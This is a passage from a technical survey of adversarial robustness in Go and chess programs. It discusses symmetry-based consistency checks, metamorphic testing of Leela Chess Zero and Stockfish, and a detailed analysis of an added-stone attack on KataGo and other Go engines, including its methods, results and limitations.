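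Something similar could happen in Go. If two features of a position always occur together in self-play, a program can't learn from those games which one matters, and an attacker may be able to separate them with one stone. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns behavior as n grows, while the board has a fixed size. The theorem rules out a learner that guarantees robustness for all distributions, but it doesn't imply that every trained program is fragile. Gourdeau and colleagues show that when the distribution is restricted, some simple classes can be learned robustly even against several flips.

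Diochnos and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on how the program learned. If all strings of n bits are equally likely and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker can raise its error to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits. For n = 1,000 that is 37 bits. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all strings are equally likely, though, and positions from real Go games are far from equally likely.

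### Wrong changes and missed changes

There are two kinds of exact-in-the-ball error. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both for an input x that the program gets right and a changed input z within distance ε. In a sensitivity adversarial example, the program changes its answer, so h(z) ≠ h(x), and the right answer is assumed to have stayed the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the program keeps its answer, so h(z) = h(x), although the right answer has changed.

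Research on images has mostly studied classifiers that change their answer when they shouldn't, but image classifiers also keep their answer when it should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to withstand changes within a norm limit made this second error more often than undefended classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels, and robust classifiers still labelled it "3".

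Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier that was proven, for 87% of the test images, to give the same answer everywhere within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. When they edited digits by hand within that distance, people gave 88% of the edited digits a new label. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed a constant answer in a region where the right answer changed.

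Training a Go program to give the same answer on every board within one stone of the original would teach it to ignore the stone at Q16 and start a ladder that fails. The cyclic attack on KataGo also exploits a failure to notice a change, because the program still treats a large group as safe when the group is about to be captured.

A chess program's strength affects which small changes to a position alter its output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, looks ahead to future moves when used without search. The researchers took 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a smaller version of it did not. They generated many random edits to each position, each affecting a single square or piece, and kept those that had a large effect on Leela's top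 move but little effect on the smaller network's output.

In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate from h4. The edit is on h6, on the same file as the rook. A network that evaluates the position by its general appearance may well miss the edit, but one that follows the line of play should not. The smaller network's steady output is not strictly an invariance adversarial example, because the network also got the original puzzle wrong.

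*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) points out that edited positions also lack earlier moves, because they come from no actual game. This later study of Leela therefore repeated its tests with the current position copied into every history slot, and again with a version of the network that ignores history. Without such checks, an experimenter might mistake a program's reaction to the odd history for a reaction to the edit.

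### Who decides the right answer

Jenner and colleagues chose their edits by their effect on Leela's preferred move, not by proving that the best move had changed. That was adequate for studying how Leela works, but calling an output wrong requires knowing c(z), the right answer for the edited position.

This answer always exists in Go. Superko rules out repetition, so every game ends. One can in principle work backwards from the finished games to find each state's game-theoretic value, meaning who wins from it if both sides play perfectly. The XOR rule gives this value quickly for Nim, but nobody can compute it for most states on a 19×19 board because there are far too many possible continuations. The exceptions are mostly states near the end of a game. Players can read out a ladder or the fate of a small group much earlier, but that settles only part of the board, and the winner may depend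 on the rest.

People can judge whether a change to an image alters its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues asked several people to label each changed digit and accepted a new label if at least 70% agreed on it. This method does not work for Go programs that play better than any human. Go positions also lack the labels that image datasets supply for unchanged images, so the constant-in-the-ball definition needs a judge too. The prediction-change definition doesn't need a judge, but it would count a correct response to the stone at Q16 as a failure.

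A better measure of distance would not remove the problem. Suppose any two positions with the same winner were closer together than any two with different winners. One could then find the winner of any position by checking whether it is nearer to a known win for Black or a known win for White. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the original task, which for Go would mean knowing the winner of every position.

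An attacker who makes only changes that provably preserve the position's value does not need a judge. For other changes, a stronger program can serve as the judge, but the experiment then records disagreements between two programs as mistakes.

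## Changes that leave the position the same

Rotating the board, swapping the two colours, or reaching the same position by a different order of moves leaves the value of a Go state the same, and no judge is needed to confirm this. These changes therefore satisfy the second assumption behind the ε-ball, even if every stone moves. For them, the constant and exact definitions of robust error are equivalent, and a program that gives different answers for the two boards is wrong about at least one of them.

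### Eight views of one board

The rules of Go depend only on which points are neighbours, so any rearrangement of the board that keeps neighbours together preserves liberties, captures and territory. A square grid has eight of these symmetries: four rotations (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections (left to right, top to bottom, and across either diagonal). Together they leave C4 in place or move it to D3, Q3, R4, R16, Q17, D17 or C16. In the ladder described earlier, a left-to-right reflection moves Black's atari from C4 to R4 and White's ladder-breaking stone from Q16 to D16.

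Rotating the board can change 360 of the 361 points, since only the centre always stays in place. This is close to the largest possible change in Hamming distance, but it has no effect on the game.

Let g be one of the eight symmetries, g·s the state after applying g to the stones, the bans and the history, and g·a the point to which g takes the move a. A consistent network satisfies

v(g·s) = v(s) and p(g·a | g·s) = p(a | s).

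When the board is rotated, the value should stay the same, and each move should keep its probability at its new location. Comparing only the move the program plays can be misleading. For example, an empty board looks the same after every rotation, but the program has to open in one corner, so its choice cannot rotate with the board. A fair test compares the move probabilities or accepts any equally good move.

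Exchanging the colours gives an equivalent position only if the turn, any ko ban and the komi change sides along with the stones. Suppose Black leads by 3 points on the board and White receives 7.5 points of komi, so that White wins by 4.5. After a full exchange, Black receives the komi and wins by 4.5. If the komi stays with White, White wins by 10.5 instead. A full exchange keeps the best move on the same point and the value the same for the player to move, but a value given from Black's side changes sign.

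### The same board with a different past

Two games can reach the same position through different move orders. In one, Black plays D4, White Q16, Black Q4 and White D16. In the other, Black plays Q4 first and D4 third. Both sequences leave the same stones on the board and the same player to move, so a consistent program should give both states the same value and the same best move.

Many networks, however, receive different inputs for the two games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 predecessor to AlphaZero, takes 17 planes, which are 19 by 19 grids of numbers. For the current position and each of the seven before it, one plane marks the stones of the player to move and another marks the opponent's. The last plane records whose turn it is. In the example, the boards after the first and second moves differ at two points each, so four input numbers differ although the Hamming distance between the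 final positions is 0. KataGo's network, as Wu described it, receives the locations of the last five moves, so its inputs for the two games can also differ.

History planes also complicate experiments that add stones. Lan and colleagues represent a state as its list of moves and append two more moves, one of which may be a pass. Suppose it is Black's turn, Black adds a stone, and White passes. Let X₀ be the original position, X₁ the position one move earlier, and so on, with no captures or passes between these positions.

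| Place in the input | Before | After | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | X₀ | X₀ plus the stone | 1 |
| One move ago | X₁ | X₀ plus the stone | 2 |
| Two moves ago | X₂ | X₀ | 2 |
| Three to seven moves ago | X₃ to X₇ | X₁ to X₅ | 2 each, 10 in all |

The edit adds one stone but changes 15 input numbers, 14 of them in the planes for earlier positions. If Black passes and White adds the stone, 14 numbers change, and if both add a stone, 16 change. Adding two stones therefore changes the network's input hardly more than adding one. As with the edited chess positions, the network may blunder because of the history rather than the added stone, and Go networks do rely on the last move.

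Under the ordinary ko rule, the program needs the move history to tell whether a ko ban applies and whether the last move was a pass. If two histories match on both and lead to the same stones with the same player to move, they allow the same continuations.

Superko is harder to handle because its bans depend on the whole game, and eight positions may not be enough to determine them. The two openings above technically lead to different bans, but the difference wouldn't matter unless play cleared almost the whole board, so comparing them is still reasonable. In a position with several active kos, an experimenter has to check the bans before treating two histories as equivalent.

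*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tests whether a network accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same position. One of its examples is Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's. The networks received only a list of moves and had to predict legal next moves. A network trained on randomly generated games did well on the test, while one trained on tournament games did badly. Checking single predictions did not reveal this difference, because both networks nearly always predicted a legal next move.

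### Testing without the right answer

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a way to test programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester transforms an input and checks whether the output changes as it should.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form of a consistency check as a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, where Q must hold for the correct answers whenever P holds for the inputs. For rotation, P means that one board is a rotation of the other, and Q means that their values are equal. If P holds for the inputs but Q does not hold for the program's answers, at least one answer is wrong.

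The size of the violation also sets a lower bound on the error. Suppose the program gives values v₁ and v₂ to two equivalent states whose true value is c. Since |v₁ − c| + |v₂ − c| ≥ |v₁ − v₂|, at least one value is wrong by half the difference or more. Small differences mean little, because a value such as 0.3 is only an estimate of the result under perfect play. Values of +0.4 and −0.4 are more serious because they imply different winners for the same game.

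Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with 400 search steps per position. Rotating a chessboard normally changes the game, because pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started. So they generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights, applied the symmetries of the board, and recorded the largest difference in value, on a scale from −1 to +1. For the other checks, they used 400,000 positions from master games. The expected result should stay the same after a forced move, the only legal one, and should drift only slightly after the move the engine ranks best.

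| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Engine's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The rotation rates come from artificial positions and the colour-swap rates from real games, so they are not directly comparable. Large failures were rare but sometimes extreme. In one example, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated winning chance by 69%. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but the estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended, because that move allowed White to force mate.

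Giving the program eight times as many search steps reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which kept the positions whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, then combined and altered them. When the program used 1,600 search steps, differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions from three runs of the genetic algorithm. The attack needed neither gradients nor a judge, because it selected positions by how much the program's own evaluations differed.

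### What later tests found

*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García, 2023) applied similar checks to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation tested. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results but disputed their interpretation. The original tests searched only ten plies deep (five moves by each side) and included many random positions and chess problems.

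With the original settings and a colour swap, about 10% of pairs still failed under the loosest tolerance, which allowed a difference of up to 100 centipawns (the value of one pawn) or a large relative difference. Among positions from real games, about 1% failed. Searching deeper did not reduce failures on the original mixture of positions, but failures on real positions became much rarer at 20 plies. Martin and colleagues then gave the engine up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, and in every case it reached a depth beyond which the failures stopped.

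Martin and colleagues also traced one cause to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves, which changes when the board is rotated. The search skips branches that seem irrelevant given what it has already found, so a different order can lead to a different evaluation. When they forced the engine to use corresponding orders on both boards, more than 95% of the differences on random positions disappeared at ten plies. At 20 plies, the same change completely removed only about 10% of the differences, although around half became small.

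Martin and colleagues conclude that this is "a feature, not a bug", and that enforcing a symmetric order would take computing time without making the engine stronger. This is a sound argument about how to build a chess engine, but at least one of the two evaluations is still wrong. A check run at ten plies still finds an error at that depth. Whether an opponent can exploit it depends on the depth used in play and on whether the error changes the engine's move.

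Language models fail differently because they read the board as text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate 500 pairs of chess positions for each transformation. They counted a pair as consistent if both answers were ordinary scores within 300 centipawns of what the symmetry required.

| Transformation | Lowest share of consistent pairs | Highest share |
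|---|---|---|
| 180-degree rotation, no pawns | 1.6% (DeepSeek Chat) | 10.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Left-to-right mirror | 27.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 76.0% (DeepSeek Chat) |
| Colour swap | 32.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 77.4% (DeepSeek Chat) |

The models often misread the rotated boards. They refused to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation, and 818 of the refusals for rotated positions wrongly stated that one side had more than one king. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the usual layout of the notation, which lists Black's home rank first, whereas most of the rotated boards had White's king at Black's end.

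The unusual positions may explain some of the rotation result. In 223 pairs, the original board also allowed castling but the rotated one did not, so these pairs were equivalent only within the tolerance of a Stockfish check. The outputs date from November 2025, and five of the six models answered without a reasoning step, so the rates may not hold for later systems.

An average over answered pairs can also make a program look better by leaving out some of its failures. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average difference under rotation, but it gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs. DeepSeek Chat did so in only 32 pairs, and its average left out its refusals and its false claims of forced mate.

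### Passing every check

DeepSeek Chat had the highest score on two of these checks and the lowest on the third, so a good score on one symmetry test is weak evidence of a good score on another. A program could also pass all of them and still give wrong answers. One that judges every position to be even would pass every rotation, reflection and colour-swap test. So would one that always names the loser as the winner, because its answer stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected and switches when the colours are swapped, as a correct answer would.

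The checks compare each Go state with at most 15 others, produced by the board's eight symmetries with and without a colour swap. They do not compare the answers for one set of equivalent states with those for another. If KataGo makes the same error about a surrounded group in every orientation, rotating the board will not reveal it.

A failed check may point an attacker to a weakness, but more work is needed to exploit it because players can't rotate the board in the middle of a game. An opponent who knows that a program misplays a pattern in one corner can aim for that corner from the start, since all four corners are equivalent on an empty board.

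### Averaging over symmetries

A program can remove disagreements between orientations by evaluating all eight and taking the average:

v̄(s) = ⅛ · Σ v(g·s), and p̄(a | s) = ⅛ · Σ p(g·a | g·s),

where each sum runs over the eight symmetries. Rotating s first only changes the order of the eight terms, so the average is the same for every orientation. The formula for the policy looks up each move at its new location, which makes the probabilities turn with the board. Including the colour swap requires 16 evaluations, and a network that accepts the komi on either side.

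The average over all eight orientations may still be wrong. Suppose the network evaluates a lost position, whose true value is −1, as 0.6 in seven orientations and −0.4 in the eighth. The average is 0.475, which is the same whichever orientation the network starts from but is further from the truth than the one estimate with the correct winner. Averaging works well against errors that vary with the orientation but doesn't reduce errors common to all eight.

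Evaluating a position in all eight orientations takes eight network evaluations instead of one. With a fixed amount of computing, a program that could otherwise make 800 visits can make only about 100, and the loss from searching less may outweigh the benefit of symmetry. AlphaGo Zero used less computing by evaluating each new position in one randomly chosen orientation, so that errors partly cancelled across the search tree. It also trained on all eight versions of every position. Neither step guarantees equal answers for all eight versions. Silver and colleagues dropped both steps from AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

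A player can be asymmetric even if its network is exactly symmetric. If two moves have equal scores and the search takes whichever comes first in a list, rotating the board can change its choice, much as the order of moves did in Stockfish. Averaging over orientations also doesn't stop the history planes from affecting the network's output. A position can have far too many possible histories to average over, so the direct remedy is to leave out past moves and give the network only the bans and passes that affect play. Different move orders then give the same input, but the network loses any useful hints from recent moves. Symmetry also helps in some proofs of robustness, where one calculation can cover several equivalent inputs.

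## Adding stones that should not matter

A Go state has at most 15 other symmetric equivalents, so symmetry gives an attacker few boards to try. There are far more ways to add a stone that makes no difference, and Lan and colleagues based their attack on this. They take a position from a real game, add one or two such stones, and look for a case where the program's evaluation or move becomes badly wrong. This is a state-edit attack, which changes the state directly, whether or not play would have led there. Unlike a rotation, an added stone is not guaranteed to be harmless, so the results depend on how well someone can judge whether it is.

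One of Lan and colleagues' examples comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. With Black to move, KataGo at 50 visits plays E1, which kills a large group of white stones. They then added stones at B19 and P1, both at least ten lines away from E1. KataGo now played E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the chance to kill the white group. Even amateurs can see that E1 is worth much more.

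### Three conditions

Let s be the original state and s′ the changed one. Besides the victim, the definition involves a verifier, a much weaker player such as a human amateur. Lan and colleagues require that:

1. s′ is very close to s in ℓ0 distance;
2. s′ is equivalent in meaning to s, and the verifier can confirm this;
3. the victim is right on s and wrong on s′, and the verifier can recognise the mistake.

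The first two conditions define the perturbation set, and the third defines success. A weaker verifier makes examples harder to find, because the mistake has to be more obvious. The search is automatic, and people checked only a sample of the results.

The third condition, that the victim must first handle the original position correctly, also separates these failures from older ones. The published version of the paper notes that ladders and long chains of stones were already known to confuse Go programs, but they do so in ordinary positions.

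Distance in this attack is the number of moves added to the game record. The attacker can add at most two moves, one for each player. In the one-stone attack, one player adds a stone and the other passes, while in the two-stone attack both players add a stone. The attacker may not recolour a stone.

### When a stone is meaningless

To judge whether s and s′ are equivalent, the attack uses an examiner, which is a stronger program. Lan and colleagues chose KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits. Its estimate V(s) is the winning chance of the player to move, from 0 to 1. An added stone a is meaningless if

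|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ η_eq,

where F(s, a) is the state after adding a and returning the turn to the same player. The threshold η_eq is 0.1, so if the player to move has a winning chance of 0.80, the chance after adding the stone must lie between 0.70 and 0.90. In the two-stone attack, each stone must pass this test alone, and the two together must also leave V within 0.1 of its original value. The last check is needed because two stones that do nothing separately may work together.

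The definition is based on winning chances, so a stone that gains a few points can still be meaningless when one side is well ahead. In one example from Lan and colleagues, an added white stone helps White, but not enough to change the result. Their amateur verifiers had to count both sides' territory to confirm this.

Most meaningless stones were inside one player's territory. A stone in the opponent's secure territory is usually dead, and under area scoring a stone in one's own territory replaces a point that already counted. People can also check such stones more quickly. In the main Go experiments, the attack therefore considers only points whose owner is fairly certain. The examiner's network gives every point an ownership score from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and the attack skips points with scores between −0.8 and 0.8.

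This restriction can't replace the examiner. The middle of a three-point eye is normally the territory of the group around it, yet a white stone there kills the black group in the earlier example. But the restriction seems to make the examples more reliable. When Lan and colleagues dropped it, the examiner had to check more candidates, perhaps because stones outside settled territory more often have a real effect. However, the two-stone attack on the moves of KataGo's network then succeeded in every game of the four collections they tested, compared with 80% to 100% of games under the restriction.

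The examiner can itself blunder on s′, especially if its network has the same weakness as the victim's. Lan and colleagues therefore give it a hint, namely the best move it found on the original board, a*. They force this move on s′ and let the examiner evaluate the result. Since the opponent is then to move, the value for the original player is 1 minus the examiner's estimate, and the attack uses

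max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*)).

Suppose V(s) is 0.80, but the examiner overlooks the killing move on s′ and estimates only 0.45. After the forced move, it estimates the opponent's chance of winning at 0.22. The corrected value is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, so the two states count as equivalent. This correction is reasonable because a position is worth at least as much as its best move. However, taking the larger of two imperfect estimates tends to overestimate the value, so the hint can occasionally hide a real loss.

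### Wrong evaluations and wrong moves

The attack comes in two forms. A value attack targets the victim's own estimate of its winning chance, v. It succeeds if

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ η_correct and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv.

The threshold η_correct is 0.15, and η_adv is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the experiment. Even when η_adv is 0.5, the victim and examiner never favour the same player, because two values on the same side of 0.5 can't differ by that much. Lan and colleagues tried several values for η_eq and η_correct and kept the pair whose results people found easiest to understand.

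A policy attack targets the move. Let a be the victim's preferred move on s and a′ its preferred move on s′, and let Q be the examiner's value for a move. A different move isn't necessarily a mistake, so the attack has four requirements:

- a is good on the original board: |Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ η_correct.
- a′ is bad on the changed board: |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv.
- a is still good on the changed board: |Q(s′, a) − V(s′)| ≤ η_eq.
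- a′ would also have been bad on the original board: |Q(s, a′) − V(s)| ≥ η_adv.

The last two requirements let the human verifier compare the same two moves on both boards. They also exclude cases in which the added stone changes which of the two moves is right. No move can lower the winning chance by more than its starting value, so the policy attack skips every state where V(s) is below η_adv.

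### Searching without asking the examiner every time

In a game of about 300 moves with about 150 legal moves at each turn, there are about 45,000 single stones to test. At 800 visits each, the examiner would need 36 million network evaluations to find which stones are meaningless, before trying any pairs. After removing meaningful stones and states that were hard for the examiner's own network, Lan and colleagues still had about 600,000 changed states per game. Examining them all would take another 480 million evaluations.

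They avoid most of this work with a short inequality. For any changed state,

v(s′) − V(s) = [v(s′) − V(s′)] − [V(s) − V(s′)].

In a successful value attack, the first bracket has a size of at least η_adv, and the second has a size of at most η_eq. Subtracting the second can therefore bring the total no closer to zero than η_adv − η_eq:

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η_adv − η_eq.

To compute the left side, the attack needs only the victim's evaluation of the changed state s′ and the examiner's evaluation of the original state, which it computes once and reuses for every pair of added stones. If the inequality fails, the attack can discard s′ without running the examiner to get V(s′).

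With η_adv = 0.5 and η_eq = 0.1, the difference must be at least 0.4. Suppose V(s) = 0.80 and the victim's estimate for the original state is close enough to count as correct. The table shows three possible estimates for a changed state.

| Victim's v(s′) | Difference from V(s) = 0.80 | Examiner's V(s′) | Difference from V(s′) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.53 | success |
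| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.43 | error too small |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | not needed | – | discarded |

In the first row, the examiner's two values also differ by only 0.02, so the states are equivalent and the attack has succeeded. In the last row, the states would be equivalent only if V(s′) were between 0.70 and 0.90, so the victim's error could not exceed 0.45. The filter never discards a real success, although it passes some failures, such as the second row. At η_adv = 0.7, the minimum difference is 0.6 and the attack would discard all three. In practice, the filter removed more than 99% of the changed states. The policy attack uses a similar shortcut, first checking whether a′ would have been bad on the original board.

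The attack also saves work by going through each game backwards. If a stone would gain something late in the game, it would probably have gained something one move earlier too, because the territory it takes was still available. Once the attack has marked a stone as meaningful, it can usually skip that stone in all earlier states. In the detailed algorithm, the attack checks the mark each time with a quick evaluation and runs the examiner in full only when the result differs from the mark.

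Lan and colleagues prove that a meaningful stone is also meaningful one move earlier under three assumptions: the order of moves doesn't matter, the game's last move is the best one with or without the extra stone, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. They say these assumptions hold in most states. The third fails for the three-point eye, where a black stone at one end kills Black's own group.

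Together these steps greatly reduce the number of network evaluations. In the two-stone policy attack on KataGo at η_adv = 0.5, the victim evaluated 128,228 states per game on average, and the examiner evaluated 666. The examiner needs 800 network evaluations per state, so the total was about 661,000 per game. Having the examiner check all 128,228 states would have raised it to about 103 million, or 155 times as many.

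### Results without search

Lan and colleagues attacked four programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. KataGo was by far the strongest and won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero. The main test used 99 games from five sources: two sets of games between versions of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, and two sets of finals from professional tournaments. A sixth set contained amateur games from the Fox online server.

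An attack on a game succeeds if it finds at least one adversarial state in it. The percentages are therefore shares of games, and the share of changed boards that fool a program is much smaller. Each column of the table is headed by its value of η_adv, and each cell gives the figure for one added stone, then the figure for two. The attack tries two stones only after one has failed, so the second figure appears to include games where one stone was enough.

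| Victim, no search | Value attack, 0.5 | Value attack, 0.7 | Policy attack, 0.5 | Policy attack, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% / 100% | 86% / 94% | 70% / 92% | 55% / 82% |
| Leela Zero | 90% / 98% | 70% / 84% | 92% / 97% | 75% / 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% / 100% | 65% / 87% | 93% / 97% | 77% / 88% |
| CGI | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 87% / 96% | 75% / 89% |

Even at η_adv = 0.9, where the victim must be almost completely wrong, two stones were enough for a value attack on KataGo's network in 62% of games and a policy attack in 48%.

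Lan and colleagues also compare the programs by how many states the attack had to try. For two-stone value attacks at 0.5, it tried about 40 against CGI, 6,000 against KataGo, 11,000 against ELF and 38,000 against Leela. KataGo, the strongest program, thus ranked third in the robustness of its evaluations. It ranked first in the robustness of its moves, where the order of the programs roughly matched their playing strength.

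The attack worked on games by players of every level, but it succeeded least often on AlphaGo Master's games against human champions, all of which AlphaGo won. Lan and colleagues suspected that lopsided games are easier to judge. To test this, they generated games between a strong KataGo with 800 visits and a weaker KataGo network with varying numbers of visits. When the weaker side had only five visits, the one-stone policy attack at η_adv = 0.7 failed in all 20 games. Success rates rose as the sides became more equal. A low success rate may therefore be due more to games that are easy to judge than to the victim's robustness.

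### Results with search

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of search only for KataGo, using the AlphaGo Zero self-play games with η_adv set to 0.5. Again, the first figure in each cell is for one added stone and the second is for two.

| Visits | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 84% / 100% |
| 5 | 89% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 89% / 95% | 95% / 100% |
| 25 | 84% / 89% | 79% / 100% |
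| 50 | 53% / 58% | 21% / 68% |

A very small search made KataGo's moves slightly more vulnerable to a single added stone than no search. More visits helped considerably, particularly against one-stone policy attacks. But 50 visits can be too few when the network gives the right move a very low probability. In the example at the start of this section, KataGo still hadn't recognized that E1 was good after 50 visits.

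According to the official abstract, the attack makes KataGo play a losing move in 58% of games at 50 visits. That description fits the policy attack, whose rate in the table is 68%. The 58% is the rate for the value attack, in which KataGo misjudges the position but does not necessarily play a bad move. The version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has the same wording and table. Elsewhere the paper gives success rates "over 58%" for KataGo with search, which is correct for the two-stone attacks if it means at least 58%.

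The collection contains 19 games, so 58% is 11 games and 68% is 13, a difference of only two. If these games were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 19 would run from about 36% to 77%. The fall from 25 to 50 visits is much larger, but these results don't show whether the attack would still work at the hundreds or thousands of visits common in serious play. Lan and colleagues defend the choice of 50 by noting that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, was superhuman with that many.

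### What amateurs could confirm

The second and third conditions require that a much weaker player can check the example. Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples, drawn at random from all their experiments, to three amateurs ranked from 2 kyu (a reasonably experienced club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur).

In the first study, the amateurs saw the original board and the added stones. They quickly confirmed that the stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and agreed about the other 10% after more thought and discussion. One of the harder cases was a stone at J3, which looked useful because it could capture a black stone at J2.

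In the second study, the amateurs saw the victim's moves before and after the change. They recognised every new move as a mistake that turned a win into a loss when the victim was a network without search, but only 70% when it used search. Search tends to rule out plainly bad moves, so the remaining mistakes are subtler. Because the amateurs saw the better move as well, the study shows only that they could recognise the mistake with help, not that they would have found the right move themselves.

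The abstract describes the 90% as the share of examples that lead to an obviously inferior move, but in the body of the paper it is the share of added stones that the amateurs quickly confirmed as meaningless. The difference matters for the attacks on search because the third condition requires the verifier to recognise the mistake. The 30% that the amateurs could not recognise therefore do not meet the paper's own definition.

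### Distracted by the last move

Many policy attacks succeed because the network relies too heavily on the most recent move. In the example with E1, KataGo's network finds the right move without search, even with the two extra stones on the board, if its input shows E3 as White's last move. If the input shows a pointless stone as the last move, the network chooses a move elsewhere. Relying on the last move is reasonable in normal games, where a good player's last move usually indicates which area of the board is most important.

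Lan and colleagues used this observation to build a simple defence. They make a second version of the state, s̄, with the same stones but with the last few moves in a different order, so that another move comes last. They then average the two policies:

p_r(a | s) = ½ · [p(a | s) + p(a | s̄)].

On the AlphaGo Zero games, this cut the success rate of the policy attack on KataGo's network from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. These results are better than KataGo's with 25 visits, and the method needs only one extra network evaluation. It works only if the reordered moves are legal.

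Because the defence leaves every stone where it is, the failures it prevents come at least partly from the move history. It is less clear how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from the stones, since the average still gives half its weight to the misleading history. A cleaner test, which Lan and colleagues do not report, would give the original and changed boards the same neutral history, as the later study of Leela Chess Zero did.

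### Could an opponent do this?

Wang and colleagues, who attacked KataGo by training an opponent against it, object that the changed states are unrealistic, first because of their move history. The victim is to move in the original state, so one of the two appended moves is the victim's and the other is its opponent's. In the resulting history, the victim has just wasted its turn on a pointless stone or, in some one-stone attacks, on a pass. A good program seldom does this when a decisive move is available.

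They also argue that an opponent can play a pointless stone of their own but can't make the victim play one. An attacker who could choose the victim's moves wouldn't need such subtle tricks, because they could make the victim resign or play the worst move on the board.

This objection is strong if the question is whether someone can beat KataGo in a match. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify adversarial states but not steer a program into them. They argue in turn that the opponent trained by Wang and colleagues wins only through an unusual scoring rule. That was true of the first such opponent but not of the later cyclic attack.

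In the published paper, Lan and colleagues instead ask whether these programs learn general knowledge that applies "to any legal state". Every changed state in the attack is legal, since legal moves and passes lead to it. A person who understands why E1 kills the white group can still see that it does after a stone is added at B19. If a program can't, its skill depends partly on how closely the board and move history resemble the program's training games.

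This reply is partly convincing, because people often use Go programs to review amateur games, and amateurs do waste moves just before a decisive fight. The program then receives the same kind of history that Wang and colleagues call unrealistic. But the odd history is still a problem for a claim about general knowledge of positions, because the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the added stones.

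In an appendix, Wang and colleagues still call altered boards a useful tool for finding blind spots, and they construct one by hand. It has a large white group on the right and several separate columns of black stones. It is Black's turn, and Black can always win by a simple method. If White plays between two black groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. Eventually the black stones surround the white group and capture it. When KataGo played this position against itself, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method is hard for KataGo because missing a single reply in a long series of moves is enough to lose.

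### Judging KataGo by KataGo

On the hand-made board, Black's method proves who should win, so no examiner is needed. The experiments with added stones rely on the examiner's judgement instead of a proof. When KataGo is the victim, the examiner is the same kind of program with more search, and this circularity can affect the results.

If the examiner and the victim make the same mistake on the changed board, the examiner's value falls along with the victim's, so the two states no longer count as equivalent and the attack misses a real adversarial example. The hint recovers some of these cases. Missed examples make KataGo look more robust than it is.

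The opposite error is more damaging. If an added stone changes the result, and the victim evaluates the new position correctly but the examiner doesn't, the attack records the victim's correct answer as a mistake. This is probably uncommon, since the examiner searches with many more visits than the victim, and the amateurs eventually agreed that all the added stones in the sample were meaningless. The evidence is weakest for the 30% of errors with search that people could not recognise, because it consists of KataGo's own evaluation. The problem is smaller when the victim is Leela Zero, ELF or CGI, because the examiner is then a different and stronger program.

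Fluri and colleagues class this method with those that need a better judge than the victim. They prefer checks such as rotation, which never raise a false alarm, even if they find fewer errors. Adding a supposedly meaningless stone can raise a false alarm, but it gives the attacker about 600,000 states per game to search.

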